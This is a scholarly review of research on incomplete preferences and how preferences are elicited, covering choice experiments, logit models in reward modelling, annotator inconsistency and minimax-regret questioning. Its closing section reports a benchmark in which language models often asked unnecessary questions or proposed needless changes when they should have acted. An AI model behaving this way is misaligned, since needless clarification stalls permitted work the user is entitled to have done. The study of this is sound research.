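Someone who may pick only one option cannot report a tie. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes the gift-card experiment that also tested Eliaz and Ok's model. Its 273 participants could pick as many items as they liked from 50 menus, where each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20. Anyone who picked a whole menu would get one of its items at random. Anyone who picked part of a menu would choose again later, with a charge for going outside their first selection. Of the participants, 135 could also pick nothing, at a smaller charge.

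Of these 135, 51 per cent picked nothing at least once. They did so on 12 per cent of menus with two items but only 4 per cent of menus with four. They also took longer to decline larger menus, about 6 seconds for two items and 13 for four, so they were probably not just clicking through to the end.

Allowing for ties, 13 per cent of the free group were perfectly consistent, compared with 4 per cent of the forced group. Correcting for skipped menus makes no difference here, because random choosers were almost never perfectly consistent. Within the free group, 14 of the 69 people who sometimes declined to choose were perfectly consistent, compared with only 3 of the 66 who never declined.

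Gerasimou then looked for the model that best described each person, and accepted it if it got no more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. For 37 people in the free group, the best model was one in which they choose an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise decline. Ordinary utility maximisation was best for 30, and Eliaz and Ok's model for 7. None of the three described the other 61 well enough. The classifications were also unstable. Of the 74 people with a good fit, only 15 had the same best model in the first half of the session, the second half and overall. Another 17 moved from a model with gaps in their preferences to one without, which is consistent with working out their preferences along the way.

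Picking everything is also ambiguous. In the forced group, 71 per cent picked everything at least once, compared with 60 per cent of those who could decline. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that some people who cannot say "I don't know" will say "any of these" instead. Others may enjoy leaving the result to chance, or may stop looking once they find a few items that are good enough.

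Bouacida's experiment gave people a reason to report every tie. His 214 participants chose from menus drawn from four paid tasks, such as adding numbers or checking spelling. They could pick several, and a random draw decided which they had to do. In some rounds each extra pick earned a bonus of a fraction of a cent, so someone indifferent between two tasks should pick both. The bonus could also lead people to add a task they liked slightly less, so Bouacida compared the answers with and without it. For 18 per cent of participants the two sets of answers matched on every menu, and 97 per cent of these people chose as if they had a single complete ranking with ties.

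More than half of all selections contained several tasks. But a single ranking with ties fitted only 40 per cent of participants' choices in the bonus rounds, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of them. A model in which each person had one complete ranking, but a standard for "good enough" that varied with the menu, accounted for 96 per cent.

These results are a reason not to treat every inconsistency as a gap, but they are not good evidence that gaps are rare, because nobody in the experiment could decline to choose. A participant who could not rank spelling against arithmetic had to pick at least one, and the bonus encouraged them to pick both, as it would if they were indifferent.

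### Why the estimates differ so much

| Experiment | What undecided people could do | What happened if they did | Share who did so at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and co-authors | Answer "I do not know" | The experimenter chose for them | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Defer | They might pay £1 or 50p | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, main sample | Answer "I don't know" | The estimate ignored the answer | 39% |
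| Gerasimou | Pick nothing | They might pay a small charge | 51% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, hidden amounts | Answer "I don't know" | The estimate ignored the answer | 76% |
| Cubitt and co-authors | Mark rows as "not sure" | Nothing | 87% |

The figures are highest where declining is free, and lower where it costs money or hands the choice to somebody else. A charge deters people who would decline idly, but it also deters people who are really unsure but wouldn't pay 50p to decline. Designs that let people randomise also tend to give high figures, because some people like to hedge. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, about a third of those who repeatedly randomised were always willing to pay to do so.

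The unit counted matters as much as the price. Nielsen and Rigotti's results could be reported as 3 per cent of comparisons in which people reported a gap, 39 per cent of people who ever reported one, or 98 per cent of people who ever reported one or reversed a ranking. Any count of people who ever did something also rises with the number of questions asked.

Researchers also decide how hard the questions are. Cubitt and co-authors used lists in which a sum of money rises in small steps, so nearly everyone passes through the region where they are unsure. Most of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles were easy to rank. The patient, for example, cannot rank Surgery against Drug if Surgery's independence score is between 2.5 and 5. A researcher who asked about scores of 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 would find a gap every time, and one who asked about 1, 2, 6 and 8 would find none.

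Records of everyday choices do not offer an easy way round this. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro (2025) shows with Daniel Cajueiro that when researchers cannot choose the menus, checking whether a person's choices fit some incomplete preference becomes computationally hard. How common gaps in preferences are probably depends on which options people are asked to compare.

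## What forced comparisons miss

Unlike researchers who study indecision, those who need a decision rule usually give people no way to express it. They ask people to make many forced choices between two options, fit a logit model to the answers, and act on the fitted utilities as though these were what people want. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, describe projects of this kind about whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, who should receive a donated kidney and how to share out donated food.

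Engineers train language models in much the same way, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

Forced comparisons reveal little about hesitation. If a patient who has to choose between Surgery and Drug picks each half the time, the logit model gives the two treatments equal utility. A rule based on those utilities will then always choose the improved operation over Drug, although the patient still can't rank those two. A patient who agonises for an hour before picking Surgery also looks the same in the data as one who never had any doubt.

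### Several priorities and two thresholds

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities, each with its own utility function and a weight. The weights add up to 1. To compare options A and B, the person adds up the weighted advantages of A on the priorities that favour A, which gives E(A), and does the same for B. Two thresholds, τ and κ, then determine the person's state of mind:

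- indifference, if E(A) + E(B) is less than τ;
- conflict, if the sum is at least τ but the difference between E(A) and E(B) is less than κ times the sum;
- otherwise, a preference for the option with more in its favour.

Suppose the patient gives longevity and independence a weight of 0.5 each, and we divide the treatment scores by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1. Let τ be 0.05 and κ be 0.2.

| First option | Second option | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | State |
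|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Drug | 0.15 | 0.15 | Conflict |
| Improved Surgery | Drug | 0.15 | 0.14 | Conflict |
| Surgery with an independence score of 6 | Drug | 0.15 | 0.05 | Prefers Surgery |
| Improved Surgery | Surgery | 0.01 | 0 | Indifference |

Conflict persists when one option improves slightly, as incomparability does. If τ is zero, the model is a multi-utility representation in which the person prefers A to B exactly when A stays at least as good after any of the weights rises or falls by up to a share κ of its value. With κ at 0.2, the two weights can each move between 0.4 and 0.6, the range the patient gave at the start.

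Indifference here includes any case where too little is at stake, not only exact ties. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a patient who would always take the improved operation over the old one must have a τ of 0.01 or less.

The person's actual answers are a noisy version of these states. If both thresholds are zero, indifference and conflict disappear, and only the difference between E(A) and E(B) affects the answer. Flanigan and Si prove that this special case is the family of models with additive noise, including logit, as long as each priority can be applied to every case separately. Anyone who fits a logit model to forced choices therefore assumes that people are never conflicted and that none of their priorities concerns the decisions as a whole.

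### A priority that no single case reveals

The second assumption fails even for a common priority such as equal shares. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a rule assigns each of two equally valuable goods to one of two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann's sibling gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family loyalty a weight of 0.1. Equality scores 1 if Ann and Ben get one good each and 0 otherwise. Loyalty scores 1 if Ann gets both, 0.5 if she gets one and 0 if she gets none. The sibling therefore values one good each at 0.95, both goods for Ann at 0.10, and both for Ben at 0.

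Now a researcher asks who should get the first good, without saying who will get the second. Giving the first to Ann is better for equality by a full point if the second will go to Ben, and worse by a full point if the second will go to Ann. For a person who gives the two possibilities equal consideration, these effects cancel out and only loyalty is left, so the person tends to answer "Ann", and does the same when asked about the second good. The researcher concludes that this person cares only about family and adopts a rule that gives Ann everything, which is worth 0.10 when 0.95 was available.

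More questions of the same kind would not help. Putting more weight on equality leaves less for loyalty, which makes the answers less consistent. But the researcher cannot tell a weak preference from a noisy one. Flanigan and Si prove that even a researcher who knows equality might matter cannot work out its weight from such answers.

Other priorities do affect the answers, but misleadingly. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 55 per cent of the two goods and Ben 45, and scores each rule by minus the sum of the squared differences between their shares and these targets. Giving them one good each scores −0.005, giving both to Ann scores −0.405, and giving both to Ben scores −0.605. If the second good goes to Ben, giving the first to Ann improves the score by 0.60. If the second goes to Ann, giving the first to Ben improves it by 0.40. Someone who averages the two cases therefore leans towards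 Ann for each good, and a logit model can fit their answers perfectly while wrongly implying that they want Ann to have everything.

These results depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. A real person might remember giving Ann the first good and decide it is Ben's turn. Their answers would then depend on the order of the questions, and a researcher might misread this concern for fairness as inconsistency. Asking about whole rules ("one each, or both for Ann?") would reveal the priority at once, at least when there are few rules. For larger problems, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons only to estimate the weights.

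### When undecided people have to answer

Flanigan and Si ran simulations to study conflict and indifference separately, so they made it possible to judge each case on any single priority alone. Each decision was a choice among five candidates with five features, and each question compared two candidates. The learning program used the standard logit model, which was correct whenever the simulated person had a preference. When the person was undecided but had to answer, they followed one of three habits. The results are averages over 40 sets of weights, with both thresholds at 0.25.

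| How undecided people answered | Effect on the estimated weights | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that was decisive on its own | Top feature overweighted in 38 of 40 runs | 1.1% | 17% |
| For the candidate more like themselves | Weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs | 2.6% | 39% |

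The average loss is the regret of the program's choices over 300 random decisions, as a share of the gap in utility between the best and worst candidates. It is small because a rule with slightly wrong weights still picks the best candidate most of the time. The largest loss is the regret in the worst decision anyone could construct, as a share of the largest possible gap. Such a decision may never arise. But when a hospital allocates kidneys, a small average loss doesn't help the patient whose case is the exception, and a bias towards people like oneself is worrying even when it causes little loss overall.

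Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. In a middle setting, with both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the five weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people were forced to choose and 0.34 when the program discarded every undecided answer. The forced answers produced this larger error even though they followed the logit model perfectly. Results were almost the same whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference or could only say that they were undecided.

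An undecided answer is useful because it limits the weights from both sides. If κ is 0.2 and there is no noise, a patient who reports conflict between Surgery and Drug must have a weight on longevity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas one who picks Surgery could have any weight from 0.6 to 1. The advantage disappeared at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided so often that the answer carried little information.

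The results depend most on people reporting honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they are undecided to save effort, which would cause errors in a program that treats every such answer as evidence that the options are close. In the experiments that let people decline to choose, the number who declined varied with what it cost them, which gives some reason for concern. The simulated people also never misjudged whether enough was at stake to have a view, which probably makes the method look better than it is. And the program chose each question to be as informative as possible, so a fixed questionnaire might gain less.

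Regret may also overstate the loss to someone in real conflict. It is defined here as a loss in the weighted sum of the person's priorities, and that sum ranks every pair of options, including those over which the person is in conflict. Flanigan and Si explicitly do not claim that people most prefer the rule with the highest sum.

### Giving people a coin to toss

People do use an undecided option when they have one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed about 120 people online 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children, and asked which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Half had to pick a patient. The other half could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30 per cent).

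In the forced group, 83 per cent of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. If undecided people had the same leanings as everyone else, removing their answers from the free group should give about the same figure, but it gives 89 per cent. If they had no leanings, splitting their answers equally between the patients should also give about 83 per cent, but it gives 77. McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, undecided people would have to pick the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time to produce the forced figure. Many of them therefore probably had a leaning but did not want it to decide between the patients.

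Individual pairs show what a logit model would get wrong.

| Pair | Forced group: votes for each patient | Free group: votes for each patient | Free group: coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 54 and 6 | 22 and 5 | 35 |
| 11th | 43 and 17 | 41 and 12 | 9 |
| 13th | 55 and 5 | 29 and 4 | 29 |

From the forced votes alone, the 10th pair looks much easier to decide than the 11th, and a logit model would put the 10th pair's patients further apart. But more than half of the free group wanted to toss a coin for the 10th pair, and only about one in seven did for the 11th. A lopsided vote can therefore come from a reason that almost everybody notices but many people think is too slight to decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker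 when they have to choose, but most would rather toss a coin.

People may therefore want to toss a coin for reasons other than incomparability. They may think a fair procedure is better than either choice, or be reluctant to take responsibility. The wording probably matters too, and different people might have chosen "I can't decide".

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to each person's answers. Of the 106 people who tossed a coin at least once and passed the attention checks, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people are undecided when the two patients are close in utility. Another 22 were best fitted by one in which people are undecided when both patients seem deserving, and only 5 by an ordinary logit model. A flexible neural network, which doesn't explain why people are undecided, did best for 30. Each model had only 20 answers per person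 to learn from, so any one person's classification is shaky. Still, indecision seems unlikely to have the same cause in everyone.

### Twenty people explain themselves

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public while they compared patients for a kidney. One of the three pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study: one patient would gain 10 years of life and had a dependant, and the other would gain 20 years and had no dependant. One participant chose the patient with the dependant but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". This is the second habit in the simulations, and it would appear in a logit model as a strong preference for life expectancy.

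Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision. They found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 interviews they found signs in at least two of the three comparisons. The count is generous, since it includes phrases like "I think maybe". Keswani and colleagues had also picked two of the pairs because earlier participants had wavered over them. In their own, more cautious analysis, Keswani and colleagues report that 6 participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and that 4 changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient mattered at all.

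The interviews also cast doubt on the usual formula for utility, a weighted sum of features. Some participants counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they thought the danger became serious. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. Adding an undecided option would not correct for any of this, and the simulated people in Flanigan and Si's study had none of these habits. People's accounts of their own reasoning may not be accurate, but a researcher who had only their choices could not see the problem.

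### Answers without preferences

A more radical criticism is that some answers don't express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about the annotators whose judgements train language models. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike constructed preferences, they reflect none of the person's values. People give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

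Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, where people scored exchanges with a chatbot, they found 683 pairs in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of these pairs. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases.

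They then examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions are weak evidence about annotators in general, because the sample contained only inconsistent answers. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gave anyone a reason to care. Both collections record scores rather than forced choices, so an annotator who scores a greeting erratically might still choose consistently between a good answer and a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotators have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

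Ghafouri and colleagues' most practical finding is that less consistent annotators tended to be more permissive. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But removing "noisy" annotators can also remove a more permissive opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that filtering improves the resulting language model.

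Ordinary practice has a good defence, which they partly accept. If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B in 75 per cent of contexts, engineers can reasonably train on that as a measurable weak preference. The logit model turns the split into a utility difference of 1.1 (with s = 1), and nobody needs to know whether the annotator already had the preference or made it up on the spot.

However, other processes can produce the same split. Half of the annotators might firmly prefer A while the other half have no view and pick at random. Or every annotator might pick whichever answer appears first, with A first three quarters of the time. In the first case, engineers who only have to choose between A and B can still choose A, since everyone who has a view prefers it. The random picks matter more if the engineers use the difference of 1.1 to decide how much of some other quality to give up for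 A. In the second case, the split is no evidence of what annotators prefer, but engineers can easily detect this by showing the answers in random order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend further checks, such as repeating a small share of the items and rewording others. The defence is sound for data that have passed such checks, but annotation projects seldom repeat items, so it is often impossible to tell whether the defence applies.

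### Looking beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better questions and richer noise models would still leave out too much. A preference records that someone ranks A above B but not why, and without the reasons it is hard to predict what they would want in a new situation. Like other critics of completeness, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single utility function can't represent gaps in a person's preferences, as when someone can't rank a democratic country where they risk poverty against a secure one without political freedom.

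They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and then acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. The patient completes the first stage easily, but the second gives only a range for w. A forced choice records the outcome of the third stage, and a logit model treats that outcome as if the patient had finished weighing the values.

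Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are appealing because they summarise many preferences compactly and apply to new cases. A long list of separate comparisons would do neither. They suggest alternatives that keep some of this compactness, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities for each option. These would show where a choice is hard instead of hiding it, but a system that uses them still needs some way to act when the ranges overlap.

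Their larger proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on, instead of satisfying the preferences of whoever uses it. A medical assistant might then have a duty to explain both treatments and not to press an undecided patient, regardless of any utilities fitted to the patient's answers. This would help someone with incomplete preferences, because the assistant can behave well without knowing which treatment they prefer. But people would still have to say which standards they accept, and they may be as undecided about those as about the treatments. Forced comparisons between single answers would be a poor way to ask them, since a standard, like equal shares, applies to the assistant's conduct as a whole.

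## Choosing and questioning when the preference is only partly known

A doctor may have to recommend a treatment while knowing only that the patient's weight on longevity, w, is between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, an adviser may have a set U of possible utility functions and no way of telling which one describes the person. Decision theorists have proposed at least four rules for choosing in this situation.

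- The dominance rule drops an option only if some other option has a higher utility under every function in U.
- The admissibility rule, which is Levi's test, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one function in U.
- The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- The expected utility rule puts a probability on the functions in U and chooses the option with the highest average utility.

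An option's regret under a function u is the utility lost by choosing it instead of the best option available. The largest regret of option x is therefore

MR(x) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over all u in U and all available options y.

| Treatment | Largest regret | Lowest utility | Expected utility (w uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.60, at w = 0.4 | 5.60 | 6.00 |
| Drug | 0.60, at w = 0.6 | 5.80 | 6.00 |
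| Combined | 0.36, at w = 0.4 | 5.84 | 5.95 |

Each treatment beats each of the others at some weight in the range, so the dominance rule keeps all three. The admissibility rule drops Combined, which is not best at any weight. Minimax regret chooses Combined because that treatment is never more than 0.36 worse than the best one. If every w in the range is equally likely, the expected utility rule ties Surgery and Drug and puts Combined last. Other probabilities could break the tie, but none would lead the rule to choose Combined, because the ranking depends only on the average w and Combined is not best at any w.

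Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third option that the rule does not choose. If the hospital offered only Drug and Combined, their largest regrets would be 0.26 and 0.36, so the rule would choose Drug. If it offered only Surgery and Combined, their largest regrets would be 0.24 and 0.34, so the rule would choose Surgery. Yet the rule chooses Combined when all three treatments are available. If the doctor may also toss a fair coin between Surgery and Drug, the rule no longer chooses Combined, because the coin toss has a largest regret of 0.30, compared with 0.36 for Combined.

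Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge this kind of problem but defend the rule on practical grounds. It is often hard to say how likely each utility function is, and much easier to set upper and lower limits. A recommendation that is good on average may also be far from the best for a particular person. Some clients who used such software for procurement wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be missing, and were not satisfied with good odds.

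*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses a compromise: it averages an option's regret against each rival separately, then judges the option by the highest of those averages. If w is uniform, Surgery and Drug each have an average regret of 0.15 against the other, while Combined has about 0.10 against either. This rule therefore chooses Combined, even though expected utility ranks it last under the same probabilities.

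### What a question is worth

A doctor who has time to ask a question should weigh what the answer might add against what asking will cost the patient in time and worry. Suppose w is uniform and the doctor maximises expected utility. Without asking anything, the doctor can achieve 6.00. Now suppose the patient can say whether w is above 0.5. If it is, the average w is 0.55 and Surgery has an expected utility of 6.20. If it isn't, the average is 0.45 and Drug has 6.10. The two answers are equally likely, so asking first gives

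½ × 6.20 + ½ × 6.10 = 6.15,

and the question is worth 0.15.

Once the doctor knows whether w is above 0.5, finer questions add nothing, because Surgery is best at every w above 0.5 and Drug at every w below it. Learning that w was exactly 0.57, for example, would not change the recommendation. A question about a different threshold is worth less. Asking whether w is above 0.45 is worth 0.11, and asking whether it is above 0.65 is worth nothing because the doctor already knows the answer.

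Patients don't think in terms of w, but the doctor can ask about it through a gamble, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with tea and milk. A life that scores 10 for longevity and 0 for independence has a utility of 10w. A patient who prefers it to an even chance of scoring 10 on both or 0 on both must have a w above 0.5. The doctor would learn just as much by asking the patient to choose between Surgery and Drug, but the patient has been unable to make that choice for weeks, and the gamble may be no easier.

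### Asking until the regret is small

Boutilier and colleagues turn minimax regret into a method for deciding what to ask and when to stop.

1. Find the option with the smallest largest regret.
2. If that regret is below a threshold τ, recommend the option and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask a question, remove from U every function that the answer rules out, and return to step 1.

The threshold is the largest loss the adviser is willing to risk. In an earlier paper, *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001), questioning also stops when no remaining question would reduce the regret by enough to justify the burden of asking it.

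The adviser also has to choose which question to ask. In most of their tests, Boutilier and colleagues got the best results from a strategy that focuses on two options: the one the adviser would currently recommend and the rival against which its regret could be largest. They tested the strategy with questions about upper and lower limits on utilities, but suggest it would also work if the person compared the two options directly.

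Suppose the doctor sets τ at 0.1. The current recommendation is Combined, and its largest regret is against Drug, so the doctor asks the patient to compare those two. If the patient prefers Combined, w is above about 0.516. Surgery is best throughout that range, so the doctor recommends Surgery, with zero regret. If the patient prefers Drug, w is below about 0.516 and the largest regret of choosing Drug falls to just under 0.10, so the doctor recommends Drug. One question is enough in either case, but a doctor who insisted on zero regret would also have to ask a patient who prefers Drug to compare it with Surgery.

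In a simulation of car rental with 26 features and about 62 billion possible combinations, this strategy reduced the largest regret from 18 per cent of the best achievable utility to under 2 per cent after 80 questions. A simpler strategy, which always halved the widest remaining range, did much worse because it asked many questions about cars that nobody could rent.

The actual loss is usually smaller than the guaranteed limit. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, simulated people bidding for three goods, with utilities between 0 and 1. After 20 questions, the guaranteed limit on the loss averaged less than 0.1, and the actual loss was close to zero. These results depended on how the program chose its questions. When it judged each question by its least helpful answer, it asked at most five before no others seemed worth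 asking, and the actual loss averaged 0.3. A question can be useful even if one of its answers would not reduce the regret immediately.

### When answers contradict one another

The simulated people in these tests each had a definite utility function and always answered according to it. Boutilier and colleagues' strategies also ask only questions for which every possible answer agrees with some function still in U. The record therefore never contains a contradiction, but this doesn't show that the person is consistent. A patient who tossed a coin to answer the doctor's question about Combined and Drug would also receive a recommendation whose regret is guaranteed to be below 0.1.

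Other researchers use a method they call preference-robust optimisation, which allows for contradictions. They build the set U from a person's comparisons and from general assumptions, for example that the person likes more money and dislikes risk. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) explains that they then judge each option by the lowest utility that any preference in U gives it. For the patient, this means choosing the treatment with the highest minimum utility, which is again Combined.

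The worst-case rule is more cautious than minimax regret. Suppose the hospital added a treatment that scored 5.85 for both longevity and independence. Its utility would be 5.85 at every weight, so the worst-case rule would choose it, even though Surgery might be better by as much as 0.55. Minimax regret would still choose Combined.

Suppose the patient gives contradictory answers, preferring Surgery to Drug one day and Drug to improved Surgery the next. The first answer requires w to be at least 0.5, and the second requires it to be at most about 0.483. No w fits both, so U is empty and the doctor has no value of w to calculate with. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) describes two ways to fix this.

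- The analyst can let the answers be wrong by small amounts of utility, up to a total budget. With a budget of 0.2, the patient's w could be anywhere from about 0.467 to 0.517.
- The analyst can let a limited number of answers be wrong by any amount. If one of the patient's two answers may be wrong, w is either at most 0.483 or at least 0.5.

The second repair can leave a set with a hole in it, as it does here, which makes the calculations harder. Both repairs also weaken the guarantee. In tests reported in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023), the guaranteed result got worse as the error budget grew. Someone has to decide how much error to allow, which the answers alone don't determine.

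Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, keep every answer and estimate a single utility function, treating contradictions as random logit errors. They cite evidence that people are consistent in only about 75 to 85 per cent of risky choices, which is a high error rate for any method designed for occasional mistakes.

An adviser can also use a noise model to decide when to stop asking questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, consider people who only need to find their best option. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions, many of them about options that are clearly not the best. Their method updates the ranking after each answer, asks next about the highest-ranked pair that the person has not yet compared, and stops when the estimated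 chance of losing more than 5 per cent is at most 10 per cent. In simulations, this saved between 11 and 36 per cent of the questions allowed after an initial set. Among the runs that stopped this way, at most 9.5 per cent had a loss above 5 per cent.

Errors in the model can do more damage than errors in the answers. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, simulated a person who distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, and analysed the answers as if the person followed expected utility theory. After 40 or more questions, the set of possible functions no longer contained the person's true one, and the analysis overestimated the risk. Questioning can therefore narrow the set to the wrong functions even when the person makes no mistakes.

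### If the range is the patient's actual preference

Most of these methods assume that the person has a precise utility function and that U describes only what the adviser does not yet know about it. In *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani states this assumption explicitly when describing software that recommends products, though he also notes that options may be incomparable for intrinsic reasons. Boutilier and colleagues make the assumption part of their case for minimax regret. They use "regret" to mean a possible loss that arises because the decision system is uncertain about the user's true utility, not a feeling of the person who chooses.

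The mathematics is nearly the same as in a multi-utility representation, where the set describes an incomplete preference. The two lines of research are also connected. Armbruster and Delage (2015), who were among the first to use comparisons in preference-robust optimisation, cite work on incomplete preferences by Aumann and by Dubra and colleagues in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. But the range from 0.4 to 0.6 has different implications if it is the patient's actual preference rather than a gap in the doctor's knowledge.

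The doctor's question about whether w is above 0.5 then has no value as a source of information. The figure of 0.15 depends on one of the two answers already being true. If the patient answers anyway, being asked may have created the preference they report.

The method's stopping rule also fails. No truthful answer can narrow the range, so the smallest guaranteed regret among the three treatments stays at 0.36, and a doctor waiting for it to fall below 0.1 will never stop asking questions. Boutilier and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an adviser could treat "I don't know" as near-indifference and require the two utilities to be close. If "close" means within 0.1, a patient who says "I don't know" about Surgery and Drug must have a w between about 0.483 and 0.517. The largest regret of choosing Surgery then appears to fall from 0.60 to 0.10, although the patient has only repeated that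 they cannot rank the treatments.

If the range is real, dominance is the easiest of the four rules to justify, because it drops only options that the patient ranks below another available option. The expected utility rule is much harder to defend, because there is no true w for the probabilities to describe. Averaging over the range amounts to choosing a weight of 0.5 for the patient. Minimax regret no longer limits the patient's loss relative to their true utility, since they don't have one. The figure of 0.36 instead shows how far Combined falls short of the best treatment at the weight least favourable to it. That could still be a reason to suggest Combined as a compromise, but the patient should decide whether to accept it.

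A doctor who begins with no idea of w can still ask useful questions to find where the patient's range ends. For example, the doctor might learn that the patient firmly ranks the treatments as someone with a w of at least 0.4 would. The aim is to describe the range accurately, so the doctor has no reason to keep asking until only one weight is left.

Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, developed a method with this aim. People may answer that two outcomes are incomparable, and the method records two relations, either of which may be incomplete. One ranks outcomes. The other ranks exchanges, so that a patient can say that moving from a nursing home to their own flat would be a bigger improvement than moving from the flat to a house with a garden. A utility function u fits these answers only if

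- u(a) ≥ u(b) whenever the person ranks a at least as high as b, and
- u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) whenever they rank exchanging b for a at least as high as exchanging d for c.

The functions that fit make up U, and U may still contain many different functions after the person has answered every question.

Asking about every exchange would be exhausting. With ten outcomes, a person would have to answer 45 questions to rank the outcomes and 4,950 to rank the exchanges. Jansen and colleagues propose two shortcuts and prove that both recover the person's true preferences under certain conditions. One times each comparison and treats a quick answer as a strong preference. The other asks the person to label the strength of each preference as they go. Speed often does reflect strength, but a patient might also hesitate because a question is frightening or badly worded. Labels therefore seem safer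 for medical decisions, although a patient may not use them consistently.

Jansen and colleagues also show that an adviser can sometimes identify an optimal choice before the person has answered every question. For example, suppose a patient's range for w runs from 0.52 to 0.60. The patient's preference over many conceivable treatments is incomplete, but Surgery ranks first among these three at every weight in that range, so the doctor can recommend it without asking anything more.

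### Do language models know when to ask?

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask questions only when they need to. Its rule considers every complete ranking that fits what the person has said.

- If some option is acceptable under all of these rankings, the model should act.
- If each ranking has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask about the comparison that matters.
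- If no option meets the stated requirements, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

If "acceptable" means best, a model should act for the patient whose w lies between 0.52 and 0.60, but ask the patient whose w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a patient insisted on a longevity score of at least 7 and an independence score of at least 6, none of the three treatments would qualify. Asking about w would not help, so the model should suggest relaxing a requirement. Li and colleagues apply similar rules when the goal of a group decision is unclear.

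Four models were tested on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people to one another. The problems came in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty or constraint, but only one in each pair required the model to ask or propose a change. A model that asked whenever something was missing would get many pairs wrong.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right step in 92.6 per cent of the problems, and was right about both members of a pair 85.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in problems where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14 per cent in those problems and less than 1 per cent in the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 22 and 4 per cent. Both models usually asked or proposed a change when they needed to, but often did so unnecessarily.

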